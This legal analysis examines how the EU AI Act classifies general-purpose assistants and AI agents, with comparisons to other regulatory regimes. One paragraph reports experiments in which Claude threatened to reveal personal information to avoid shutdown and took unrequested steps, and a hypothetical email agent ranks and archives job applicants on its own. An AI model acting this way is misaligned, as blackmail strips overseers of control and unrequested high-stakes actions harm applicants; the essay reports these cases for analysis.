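Suppose a hotel chain buys an assistant whose documents all forbid its use in hiring, gets around the refusals and has it rank applicants for every vacancy. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's obligations. The article expressly covers general-purpose systems. The hotel chain would therefore need technical documentation, a risk management system and a conformity assessment for software it did not build.

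The hotel chain would be much better off with the assistant whose documents don't mention hiring. On the Commission's reading, hiring was among that product's intended purposes from the start, so the chain would not have changed the product's purpose and would remain a deployer. A deployer has lighter duties than a provider, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. Employers that want to rank applicants therefore have a reason to look for a provider that accepts the high-risk label, and the provider could charge for accepting it.

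It is not settled how much use amounts to a change of purpose. The Act defines the purpose by the original provider's documents, and a manager who pastes 20 résumés into a chat window has not altered any of them. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response from a trade group for business software companies, says that any high-risk use by a customer is a change of purpose. On that view, pasting in those résumés would be enough to make the manager's employer a provider. It might be more workable to distinguish a one-off request from a practice that the employer has set up, with standing instructions to the assistant and to staff. The European Commission has promised more detail in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25.

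A company that becomes a provider in this way needs information about the assistant, such as how its maker tested it and where it performs badly. Under Article 25(2), the original maker stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider, hand over the necessary information and give reasonably expected technical access.

However, the duty to help does not apply if the original maker clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The same wording therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category and frees its maker from having to help the hotel chain. Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the suppliers will give, but a supplier that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign. The hotel chain would have somewhat better rights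 if it built its own hiring tool on the underlying model, because the Act requires model makers to document a model's capabilities and limits for companies that build systems on it. Even then, the maker can protect its trade secrets.

A bank that repurposed the assistant to assess borrowers' creditworthiness would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using it, as must certain other deployers of Annex III systems. The bank would have to describe the assistant's risks, even though its maker might have no duty to explain the assistant to the bank. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted a template for these assessments and is taking comments until January 15, 2027.

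### Industry's objections

The consultation on the draft closed on July 23, 2026, a month after the original deadline. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported business groups' concern that the Commission would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk.

The trade group BSA made this case most forcefully in a paper that September, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). No provider of a general-purpose system can technically prevent every high-risk use that it can foresee. If providers must do so to avoid the high-risk category, the test becomes what a system can do rather than what it is for. Almost every capable assistant would then be high-risk, although legislators wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models and left the high-risk category to depend on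 use.

BSA is right that the draft moves toward a test of capability, but it overstates how far. Paragraph 12 requires a provider to limit or exclude high-risk uses in its documents, but doesn't require it to prevent every such use. A provider can comply by keeping its materials consistent and selling the product accordingly. It can't advertise an assistant for every purpose and then exclude some of those purposes in the small print. That still seriously restricts a company whose business depends on selling one product to every kind of customer, which may explain why BSA objects so strongly.

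BSA's proposed remedy would probably not work. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses, but the sentence before it already makes a broadly presented system high-risk if its provider has set no consistent limits. The deletion would leave that rule in place and might widen it, since a provider could no longer argue that a particular use was too far-fetched to count. BSA would need the Commission to rewrite the rule instead.

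BSA's argument from Article 25 is better. The article covers customers who turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, so legislators must have expected some of these systems to start outside the category. In its consultation response, BSA adds that providers may not be able to see or control what customers do, and that the customer who chooses the use should be responsible for it. The Commission can reply that Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that was not high-risk to begin with, so it doesn't determine how the system should have been classified. Article 25 would also still have an effect under paragraph 12, because a provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses stays outside the category until a customer repurposes its product. BSA's point about visibility is fair for software that runs on a customer's own computers, but it is less convincing for an assistant that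 runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can often check for violations of its usage policy.

Small developers that build narrow products on other companies' models have a different interest. ACT, a trade association that represents them, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to confirm that such a product is not high-risk merely because the model inside it could rank applicants. The Commission could confirm this in one sentence. Paragraph 12 already points to that answer, since it concerns systems presented as broadly applicable, and a tool sold only for summarizing invoices is not presented that way.

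ACT also wants assurance that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning (further training a model on a company's own data) will not unexpectedly make a small company a provider. This conflicts with BSA's position that responsibility should pass to the customer as soon as it puts the assistant to a high-risk use, because many of ACT's members are such customers. ACT argues that responsibility should rest with whoever has genuine control over the risk. For a hiring tool, that control is divided between the original maker, which knows how the model behaves, and the employer, which decides which applicants it assesses.

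The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked for sample wording, positive and negative examples, and a checklist of the minimum information needed to define an intended purpose. It said companies that document their systems honestly should be able to rely on their own assessment, with sanctions only for deliberate misrepresentation. Sample wording would help small companies most, but a company could also copy a sample exclusion and keep selling to recruiters, so an authority would still have to compare the wording with the marketing.

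### Civil society and academics

The digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) worried more about systems that would escape the high-risk category. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group pointed out that general-purpose AI can become high-risk when somebody deploys it, even if the original provider never intended that. It asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. It also criticized examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight take a system out of the high-risk category, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

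This last point counts against usage policies that permit hiring with human review. If managers mostly approve the assistant's ranking, the review does little to protect applicants. Industry's best reply is that the same is true of any high-risk hiring system, since the Act also relies on human oversight for those. A careful employer with a general assistant, industry can add, may do no worse than a careless one with a certified product. But the certified product's provider must at least design it for human oversight and tell the employer what it gets wrong.

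Academics argued over much the same rule in 2023, when it was still part of the Council's text. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wrote in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* that it would make practically every large model high-risk. Developers would have to analyze and manage the risks of every conceivable use, most of which would never happen. Only the largest companies could afford this. Hacker and his coauthors preferred to concentrate the high-risk duties on actual high-risk applications. Their objection to this unnecessary work remains the best argument against classifying an assistant as high-risk when its documents don't address hiring or lending.

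More than 50 experts and organizations took the opposite view that April in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*, a brief published by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group. They warned that a standard disclaimer would let large developers pass all responsibility to smaller companies that lacked the resources and access to deal with the risks. Hacker and his colleagues had a partial answer, because they also wanted developers to share information with the companies that use their models. Paragraph 12 deals with developers whose marketing contradicts a ban in their terms. But a developer that excludes hiring thoroughly can still leave the duties with any employer that ignores the exclusion, and under Article 25(2) the developer does not have to help the employer.

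## When an AI agent has many parts and tasks, what exactly is classified?

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems, but an AI agent's boundaries and purpose can be hard to determine. Several models and tools may each perform a minor step but together decide who gets a job interview. An agent may also take on a task the Act lists as high-risk after it is sold, because a user requests it or because the agent selects it as a step toward its goal.

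The Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents," according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary." Its most specific guidance on classifying agents is a few paragraphs in the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which it planned to adopt in final form by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

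### Assessing the parts together

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision." If the combination is meant for a use listed in Annex III, all of it would be high-risk. The Commission wants to stop providers from escaping the high-risk category by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. The rule would also apply to agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

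The rule matters most for the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, among others. A component that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still qualify for the filter if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A separable component doesn't even need the filter if someone puts it into service independently and it does not contribute to a high-risk purpose.

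### Four agents and 200 applicants

Suppose a company sells employers a recruitment pipeline made of four agents. A vacancy with ten requirements attracts 200 applicants, and the employer has time for 20 interviews.

| Agent | What it does | Argument for exempting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Turns each résumé into a row in a table | It only changes the format of data |
| Searcher | Links each requirement to any passage that mentions it | Searching and linking are preparatory |
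| Filer | Puts each application in a folder according to how many requirements have a link | It sorts documents into preset categories |
| Scheduler | Offers interviews to applicants in the ten-requirement folder, then the nine, until all 20 slots are full | It only plans interviews |

None of these descriptions mentions choosing between applicants. Yet the pipeline turns down 180 people without anyone at the company having read their résumés.

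The reader's and searcher's tasks closely resemble examples in recital 53 of the Act, which mentions turning unstructured data into structured data, indexing, searching and linking. The filer's case is weaker, because the Commission would deny the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to software that scores or ranks data, and a count out of ten looks a lot like a score. The filer's provider might reply that counting involves no value judgment.

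Under joint assessment, an authority would not have to settle that argument. The four agents together select job applicants, which is a listed use, and their output determines the interview list. The pipeline is therefore one high-risk system, and the reader and searcher lose the exemptions they might have had if assessed alone.

Assessing the parts together also affects whether the system profiles people, and profiling rules out the filter. The reader handles personal data but does not evaluate anyone. The pipeline uses the same data to judge who best fits the job, so it almost certainly profiles the applicants. Its provider could not use the filter even if an authority accepted that the whole pipeline was preparatory.

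There is reason to apply the strictest requirements even to the reader, the agent that copies résumés into a table. If it records ten years of experience as one, the later agents will work from the mistake, and a qualified applicant may lose an interview. Someone who tested only the filer would not find that error.

With a different design, some of the parts could fall outside the high-risk category. If a recruiter read all 200 résumés and picked 20 people, and the scheduler only sent the invitations, the scheduler would have no influence on the choice and would probably be separable. The résumé reader might be separable too, if its table were only for the archive. If the recruiter consulted the table instead of the résumés, the résumé reader would again be influencing the decision. Whether a part is separable can therefore depend on how the employer works, which the provider has to anticipate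 before it sells the product.

Paragraph 75 also does not identify the provider when an employer buys the four agents from four companies and connects them itself. The employer seems the best candidate, because it created the combination and gave it a listed purpose. Each supplier may have correctly concluded that its own product was not high-risk. As the provider, the employer would need technical information from all four suppliers, but under Article 25 a supplier that had clearly ruled out high-risk uses would not have to help.

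Like AI law, customs law can classify parts by the function they perform together. Note 4 to Section XVI of the HS does this for machines that together perform a clearly defined function. But a customs officer classifies the machines in a particular shipment, whereas an employer can connect another tool to an agent at any time. Selecting applicants is a clearly defined function of the kind Note 4 requires, but "help run the office" is not.

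### How far joint assessment goes

The Commission's wording on agents and the filter is inconsistent. Paragraph 75 applies to linked agents only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Paragraph 90 denies the filter to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems," without repeating that condition. Read literally, paragraph 90 would deny the filter to a program that finds duplicate files merely because an agent uses it. That would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 76, which keeps the filter available for separable parts. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, evidently instead of paragraph 75. The missing condition may be another drafting error, and the Commission could easily add it in the final version.

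*High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), a legal commentary, warns that joint assessment could materially change how the filter's exemptions apply. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called the joint assessment rule "a particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems become more common.

The rule applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, and only when the linked parts serve an intended high-risk purpose. An agent that books travel does not become high-risk just because it has many components. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety benchmark for agents, overstates the rule's reach by suggesting that it could put all general-purpose models in the high-risk category.

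Joint assessment therefore does not address harm that agents cause together outside the listed uses. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models recognizes risks that arise only when agents interact, even if no single output is harmful. But *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati) points out that the code gives no guidance on how to reduce those risks or whether model providers are responsible for them.

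### An email agent starts ranking applicants

The recruitment pipeline had a listed purpose from the start, but many agents do not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares common types of agent and the rules that apply to them. An agent that ranks job candidates must meet all the high-risk requirements, while a personal assistant that manages email is mainly subject to transparency duties under the Act. Both are typically language models that can use tools, so an email agent may be able to rank job candidates without any change to its software.

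Suppose a company sells an agent for reading, drafting and archiving office email, and all the company's documents for it exclude the uses in Annex III. The table shows what might happen after an employer buys the agent.

| Event | Is the agent high-risk? | Who has a high-risk provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| It drafts replies and archives old messages | No | Nobody |
| A manager asks it once to rank the applications in the inbox | Disputed | Nobody, or the employer |
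| The employer instructs it to rank applicants for every vacancy | Yes | The employer |
| A manager asks it to cut the inbox to 20 messages, and it ranks the applicants and archives the weakest | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Under the Commission's draft, the provider must assess a system's intended use before selling it or putting it into service, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If its intended purpose includes no listed use, it cannot be high-risk under Annex III. Ranking applicants therefore does not reclassify the email agent. Its classification changes under Article 25 when someone modifies its intended purpose.

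The employer in the third row has plainly done that. It is less clear whether a single request is enough. As with a general-purpose assistant, the request could count as either a change of purpose or misuse.

*Boiling the Frog* instead puts the duties on the agent's provider. Its example is an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, and it cites the Commission's view that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. But that view concerns human reviewers, and elsewhere in the draft the Commission refers customers who change a product's purpose to Article 25. The paper's argument works better when the provider markets the agent for any task and excludes none, because the Commission would then regard hiring as an intended use from the start.

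The last row of the table is the hardest to classify. The manager never mentioned applicants, and the provider prohibited hiring uses. Article 25 covers a customer or other third party that modifies the purpose, but here the agent itself chose the task. An authority could say that the provider intended any method the agent was able to use, but this would contradict the provider's documents. The authority could also call the ranking foreseeable misuse, but the Act describes such misuse as the result of human behavior or interaction with other systems, and an agent's own planning does not fit that description well.

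The most workable approach might be to base the answer on what the employer knows. The first time the agent ranks applicants without being asked, the employer should treat this as a malfunction and correct it. An employer that finds out and lets the agent continue has in effect adopted ranking as a use, and should have the same duties as an employer that requested it. The Act does not state this rule, which would also come too late for the first group of applicants. Data protection law might help them, since Nannini and colleagues note that its provisions on automated decisions apply to recruitment agents.

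There is some evidence that agents take steps nobody requested. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude offered to deliver products in person and, when told it was a computer program, tried to contact the company's security team. In another experiment, set in a simulated company, Claude had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. When it learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they canceled the plan. These 2025 experiments show that an agent's assignment can be a poor guide to what it will do, but neither involved a listed task, so they do not show how often an email agent would start ranking applicants.

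### Limits and logs

Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's limits outside the model. A model may not follow an instruction not to delete files, so it is safer to connect it to software that offers no way to delete them. An agent that summarizes email, for example, should be able to read the inbox but not send or delete messages.

Read-only access would stop the email agent from archiving applications or sending rejections, but not from ranking applicants, which requires only reading. To prevent ranking, the provider or employer could block the agent's access to the folder where applications arrive, or make the agent ask for approval before it scores a group of people. The approval requirement depends on software that can tell scoring applicants from ordinary mail sorting, and that software will sometimes make mistakes.

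A useful log would separate actions the user requested from those the agent chose, as Nannini and colleagues suggest. It would also have to include the agent's intermediate steps, because an entry such as "archived 120 messages" would not show that the agent had marked each applicant out of ten and archived the messages from those who scored below six. If the marks were logged, an investigator could compare them with the list of people interviewed to see whether the marks had influenced the employer's decision.

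However, the Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, so that rule does not require the email agent's provider to build in records that would show the agent doing a high-risk task. An employer could demand such records in its contract, but the employers most likely to do so are those that already suspect the agent is doing such tasks.

### When a high-risk agent changes

A different rule applies to changes in an agent that is already high-risk, such as the recruitment pipeline. Under Article 3(23), a change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves from supporting decisions to making them automatically. The rule is hard to apply to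 the email agent, which never had an initial assessment to compare with its new behavior.

Nannini and colleagues explain how the rule would apply to different kinds of change. If the pipeline's searcher chooses among tools that the provider documented and tested, that is not a modification in the legal sense. If it retrains itself on recruiters' past choices and the provider did not assess this in advance, the change may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is gradual, unplanned change. For instance, the searcher might find more matches when it looks up applicants on social media, and therefore keep doing so for later vacancies.

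To detect such drift, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving a record of the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals. They say the provider should also compare the agent's current behavior with what it originally assessed, and set a threshold for reassessing the system. Without these records, the provider cannot distinguish a real change from the normal variation in a language model's answers. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced may not be sold in the EU. They wrote in April 2026 that this was already the law, but legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties.

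The EU's general product rules also fit gradual change poorly. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on those rules, treats a software change as creating a new product if three conditions hold. The change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate. It must create a different hazard or a greater risk, and someone must put the modified product on the market or into service. An agent that changes through its memory may do so without an update or new release, so it is unclear when the last condition would apply. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

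It is also unclear what has to change before an agent counts as a different system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that existing tests for modified models depend on how much someone changed a model, but don't first define the model. Agents raise the same problem. If an agent's memory is part of the system, the system changes every time the agent reads an email, but if the memory is only data that the system uses, the agent could behave quite differently after a year and still legally be the same system.

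### Does the Act already cover agents?

Nannini and colleagues agree with the Commission that the Act applies to agents. They say legislators defined AI systems by what they do so that the law would not need a new definition for each new design. The definition's references to "varying levels of autonomy" and possible "adaptiveness after deployment" both describe agents well.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, reached a similar conclusion in its June 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve*. Staes-Polet, who coauthored the report, explains in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that the Act puts requirements on both the underlying model and the agent built on it. The report gave model providers particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources, but it concluded that the technical standards for high-risk systems would probably not fully address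 the risks from agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical of the Act itself. In their view, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that providers and deployers have distinct roles. All these assumptions fit agents poorly. Classification depends on intended use, which is hard to determine in advance for an adaptable agent, so agents with serious effects on people may not be subject to the Act's main duties. Other laws may not fully cover these agents either. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover an agent that is not part of a physical product, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers only its cybersecurity.

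The two views are compatible, because a law can apply to agents and still classify them badly. The email agent that decides on its own to rank applicants supports the critics, since even an honest description of its purpose before sale would not have mentioned hiring. But a provider can prevent some of what an agent might do without predicting all of it. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the maker of a general-purpose agent platform either exclude sensitive uses, by contract and by technical means, or design the product for the strictest requirements the maker can foresee.

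They also advise providers to begin by listing the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. This seems more practical than listing every purpose, and an authority could check much of the list. For the email agent, the people affected include anyone who writes to the office, so a provider that made such a list would probably have thought of job applicants.

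An inventory made before sale still cannot show what an agent does afterward. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who check systems only intermittently lack the tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. An email agent could rank 200 applicants and archive most of their emails in an afternoon, long before an inspector had any reason to look.

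## Do other ways of writing the law avoid the problem?

The AI Act is hard to apply to assistants and agents because it classifies a system before sale by the use its provider intends. Other laws classify by a product's main effect, the service around it, its role in a decision about a person, or the size of the company that makes it. None of these eliminates boundary disputes, but some make a multi-function product easier to classify because the disputes are about something other than which function matters most.

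| Law | What decides the category | What people argue about |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on drug-device combinations | The part with the most important effect | Whether each part is a drug or a device |
| EU law on online platforms | The main component of the overall service | How much the platform controls |
| Colorado's AI law | A tool's role in a decision about a person | How much the tool influenced the decision |
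| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A list, with a ministry's confirmation on request | Whether the ministry knows all the uses |
| Compute thresholds | The number of operations in training | Whether the number still indicates capability |
| Rules for whole companies | Revenue, spending or another measure of size | Which measure catches the right companies |

### A skin wash that was part drug, part device

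The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate centers for drugs and medical devices. It assigns a product that combines a drug and a device, such as a syringe prefilled with medicine, to one lead center according to the product's "primary mode of action." The regulation quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2014) defines this as the action that is expected to contribute most to the product's intended therapeutic effects. The agency first decides whether each part is a drug or a device, and then which part contributes more. The second step resembles the essential character test in customs law.

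Prevor, a French company, makes Diphoterine Skin Wash for workers splashed with acids and other corrosive chemicals. The liquid comes in a pressurized canister and both rinses the chemical off the skin and neutralizes it. In August 2009, Prevor asked the FDA to classify the product as a device. Both sides agreed that the canister was a device, so the outcome depended on the liquid. By statute, a product is not a device if it achieves its "primary intended purposes through chemical action" in or on the body. Prevor said that about 90 percent of the effect was physical and 10 percent chemical. The FDA classified the liquid as a drug and assigned the product to its drug center.

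Prevor sued and won twice. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the decision aside because the agency had excluded any product that achieved any purpose even partly through chemistry. FDA Law Blog's *Is it a Drug or Device?*, a post by the firm that represented Prevor, adds that the agency could not cite an earlier case in which it had used that standard. The agency tried again in 2013, this time relying on whether chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to the purpose. Collyer rejected that standard too in September 2014, because contributing to a result is less than achieving it.

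In its third decision, the FDA (2015) accepted her reading of the statute and still classified the liquid as a drug. Its evidence was much better than its earlier definitions. Industry standards require a portable emergency shower to deliver 20 gallons a minute for 15 minutes, or 300 gallons in total. Prevor's largest canister held just over one gallon, and a fine mist of that volume was unlikely to prevent burns by rinsing. In one of Prevor's own laboratory tests, 2.25 liters of the liquid had the same effect on a strong base as an estimated 1,000 liters of water. Prevor's website also attributed the product's effect to its chemistry, which hurt the company's case much as Ford's brochures had hurt Ford's.

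Once the liquid counted as a drug, the main-effect test was easy to apply, because the canister only sprayed it. The rule also covers every combination and gives each one a single lead regulator. But the dispute had shifted to the earlier question of how to define each part, and it took almost five and a half years. During that time the agency had to decide how the liquid would work, assuming it did, and did not review whether the product was safe or prevented burns.

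The method would be hard to apply to an AI assistant. The same model translates a contract and ranks job applicants, so an official could not begin by sorting the parts.

### Uber, Airbnb and the overall service

An association of taxi drivers in Barcelona sued Uber because neither the company nor its nonprofessional drivers had the licenses that taxi services needed. Uber argued that it was an online intermediary, not a transport company. EU law limits the permits that governments can demand from online services but gives them much more freedom to regulate local transport. In December 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber's matching service was an integral part of an overall service whose main component was transport, so Spain could require a license.

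Two years later, the court applied the same test to Airbnb and reached the opposite result. A French association of accommodation businesses had complained that Airbnb was acting as a real estate agent without the license that French law required. The court held that Airbnb provided an online service distinct from the rentals. France could not enforce the license requirement against Airbnb because the government had never notified the European Commission of it.

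| | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways to find customers | The app was indispensable to the nonprofessional drivers | Hosts could use agents, classified advertisements and other websites |
| Price | Uber set at least the maximum fare | Hosts set the rent, with an optional tool for estimating it |
| Control over the service | Uber controlled the quality of cars and drivers and could exclude drivers | The court found no decisive influence over the rentals |
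| Category | Transport | Online service |

Airbnb also offered photography, insurance and a payment system. The court treated these services as ancillary, so they did not change Airbnb's legal category. Similarly, a hard disk did not necessarily turn a set-top box into a video recorder.

The two judgments are consistent with each other, and the test is fairly hard to evade by relabeling. Uber's description of itself as an intermediary did not help it, because the court looked at what the company controlled. A platform can still change its category by giving up control, for instance by letting drivers set their own fares. This is a form of tariff engineering, but it is more expensive than installing disposable seats, because control over prices is a large part of what makes such a platform valuable.

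The test's weakness is uncertainty. The court did not say how much weight each factor carries, so a platform that caps prices but does not vet its suppliers has to guess how it will be classified. A third judgment, in 2020, helped a little. It classified Star Taxi App, which connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers in Romania, as an online service, partly because those drivers already had a trade and other ways to find passengers.

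A bigger problem for laws meant to prevent harm is that a test based on the main component ignores minor ones by design. Ranking job applicants will rarely be the main component of a general-purpose assistant, so applicants ranked by one would usually lose the law's protection because the software also does other things, such as writing letters.

### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado regulates AI systems by the role they play in decisions about people. Its 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" on matters such as loans, medical care, housing and jobs, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Act, the first broad AI law in any US state, never took effect.

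Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's original AI Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before its planned start date of February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that they could not agree on changes in the 2025 regular session and agreed only to a delay until June 2026 in a special session. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Neither version has yet been applied to a real dispute.

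Colorado's new law drops the category of high-risk systems. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), it applies to technology that processes personal data, produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law also removes the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists among the main changes. It now mostly requires disclosure and documentation and gives rights to the people affected. CFO Dive reports that an employer that rejects someone with the help of a covered tool must describe the tool's role within 30 days.

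For multi-function products, this design has an advantage over Annex III because nobody has to decide whether an assistant as a whole is a hiring tool. The rules on consequential decisions may apply when a restaurant uses the assistant to choose a cook, but they do not apply when it uses the assistant to translate a menu, since that involves no such decision. The approach also suits the email agent that starts ranking applicants on its own, because the effect on the applicants is the same whether a manager or the agent chose the task.

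People would argue instead about what "materially influence" means. Suppose an assistant ranks 200 applicants, a manager says she read every résumé herself, and 18 of the 20 people she interviews come from the assistant's top 20. She may have followed the ranking, or she may have chosen the same strong candidates independently. To find out, an investigator would need to know when she saw the ranking and what she did afterward. The European Commission's draft guidelines on linked AI systems use almost the same words, so Europeans can expect similar arguments.

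A rule of this type is difficult to avoid through marketing, because a disclaimer on the assistant's website does not change what happened to an applicant. It is easier to avoid the rule with a token human review that makes the software look less influential than it was, which applicants can rarely detect. Developers also lose some certainty, since a company selling a general assistant cannot know at the time of sale which decisions the assistant will influence.

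### Asking the ministry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, keeps a list of areas but adds a procedure for doubtful cases. A system is "high-impact" if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in one of the areas the Act names, which include hiring and loan screening. A company must assess its own system in advance. If in doubt, it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm whether the system is high-impact, and the minister can consult a committee of experts.

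This confirmation process is AI law's closest equivalent to an advance ruling in customs, and AI providers in the EU have nothing like it. It is unclear how many Korean companies have asked for confirmation or what the ministry told them. Companies may have felt little urgency, because the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

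Confirmation changes who draws the boundary and when, but not where it is. That matters a lot to a small company that cannot risk guessing wrong. But the answer can only be as good as the description in the request. Heartland got a favorable customs ruling on its syrup without mentioning that it would take the molasses back out. The maker of a general-purpose assistant might leave out just as much without any bad intent, because it does not know how its customers will use it.

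Asking is also voluntary, so a company that expects an unwelcome answer can rely on its own assessment instead. The procedure will therefore help companies that are honestly unsure more than it will prevent evasion. Its wider value would depend on whether the ministry publishes its answers, as U.S. customs does.

### Counting training operations

A numerical threshold seems to avoid the problem. The AI Act uses one in its separate chapter on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in the class with "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Such a model may translate, write software and rank applicants, but it has only one total for training compute, so officials don't have to choose among its functions to classify it.

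Exceeding the EU's threshold only creates a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission but can argue that the model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can place a model with less compute in the class on other grounds. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, relies more heavily on its compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers that also exceed a revenue threshold, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

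Compute is a proxy for capability here, much as color once was for the quality of sugar, and progress is weakening the connection in a similar way. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published internal data on how its models had improved. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Unless California counts operations that Kaplan left out, even the record-setting models in this group are not "frontier models" under SB 53.

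The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a model just under a threshold *T* performs as well as an older model trained with

*T* × *g*^*t*

operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of the yearly improvement. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Another group put the factor at about 3, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4. Over three years, these figures compound to between 23 and 64. A model just under the EU's threshold could then match one that had originally needed between 2.3 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 operations. The range is rough, and the estimate of 3 comes from falling prices, so the three figures do not all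 measure the same thing.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too much. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that as chips improve and investment grows, more developers may cross the threshold, including ones legislators did not have in mind. In Schauer's terms, the threshold can be both overinclusive and underinclusive, because it may cover a company that trains a mediocre model wastefully but not one that trains a more capable model efficiently.

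Regulators could measure something closer to capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that this leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Kaplan's figures, as given by Radar Digital, three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. This comparison is more persuasive than one across companies would be, because it stays within one company's data.

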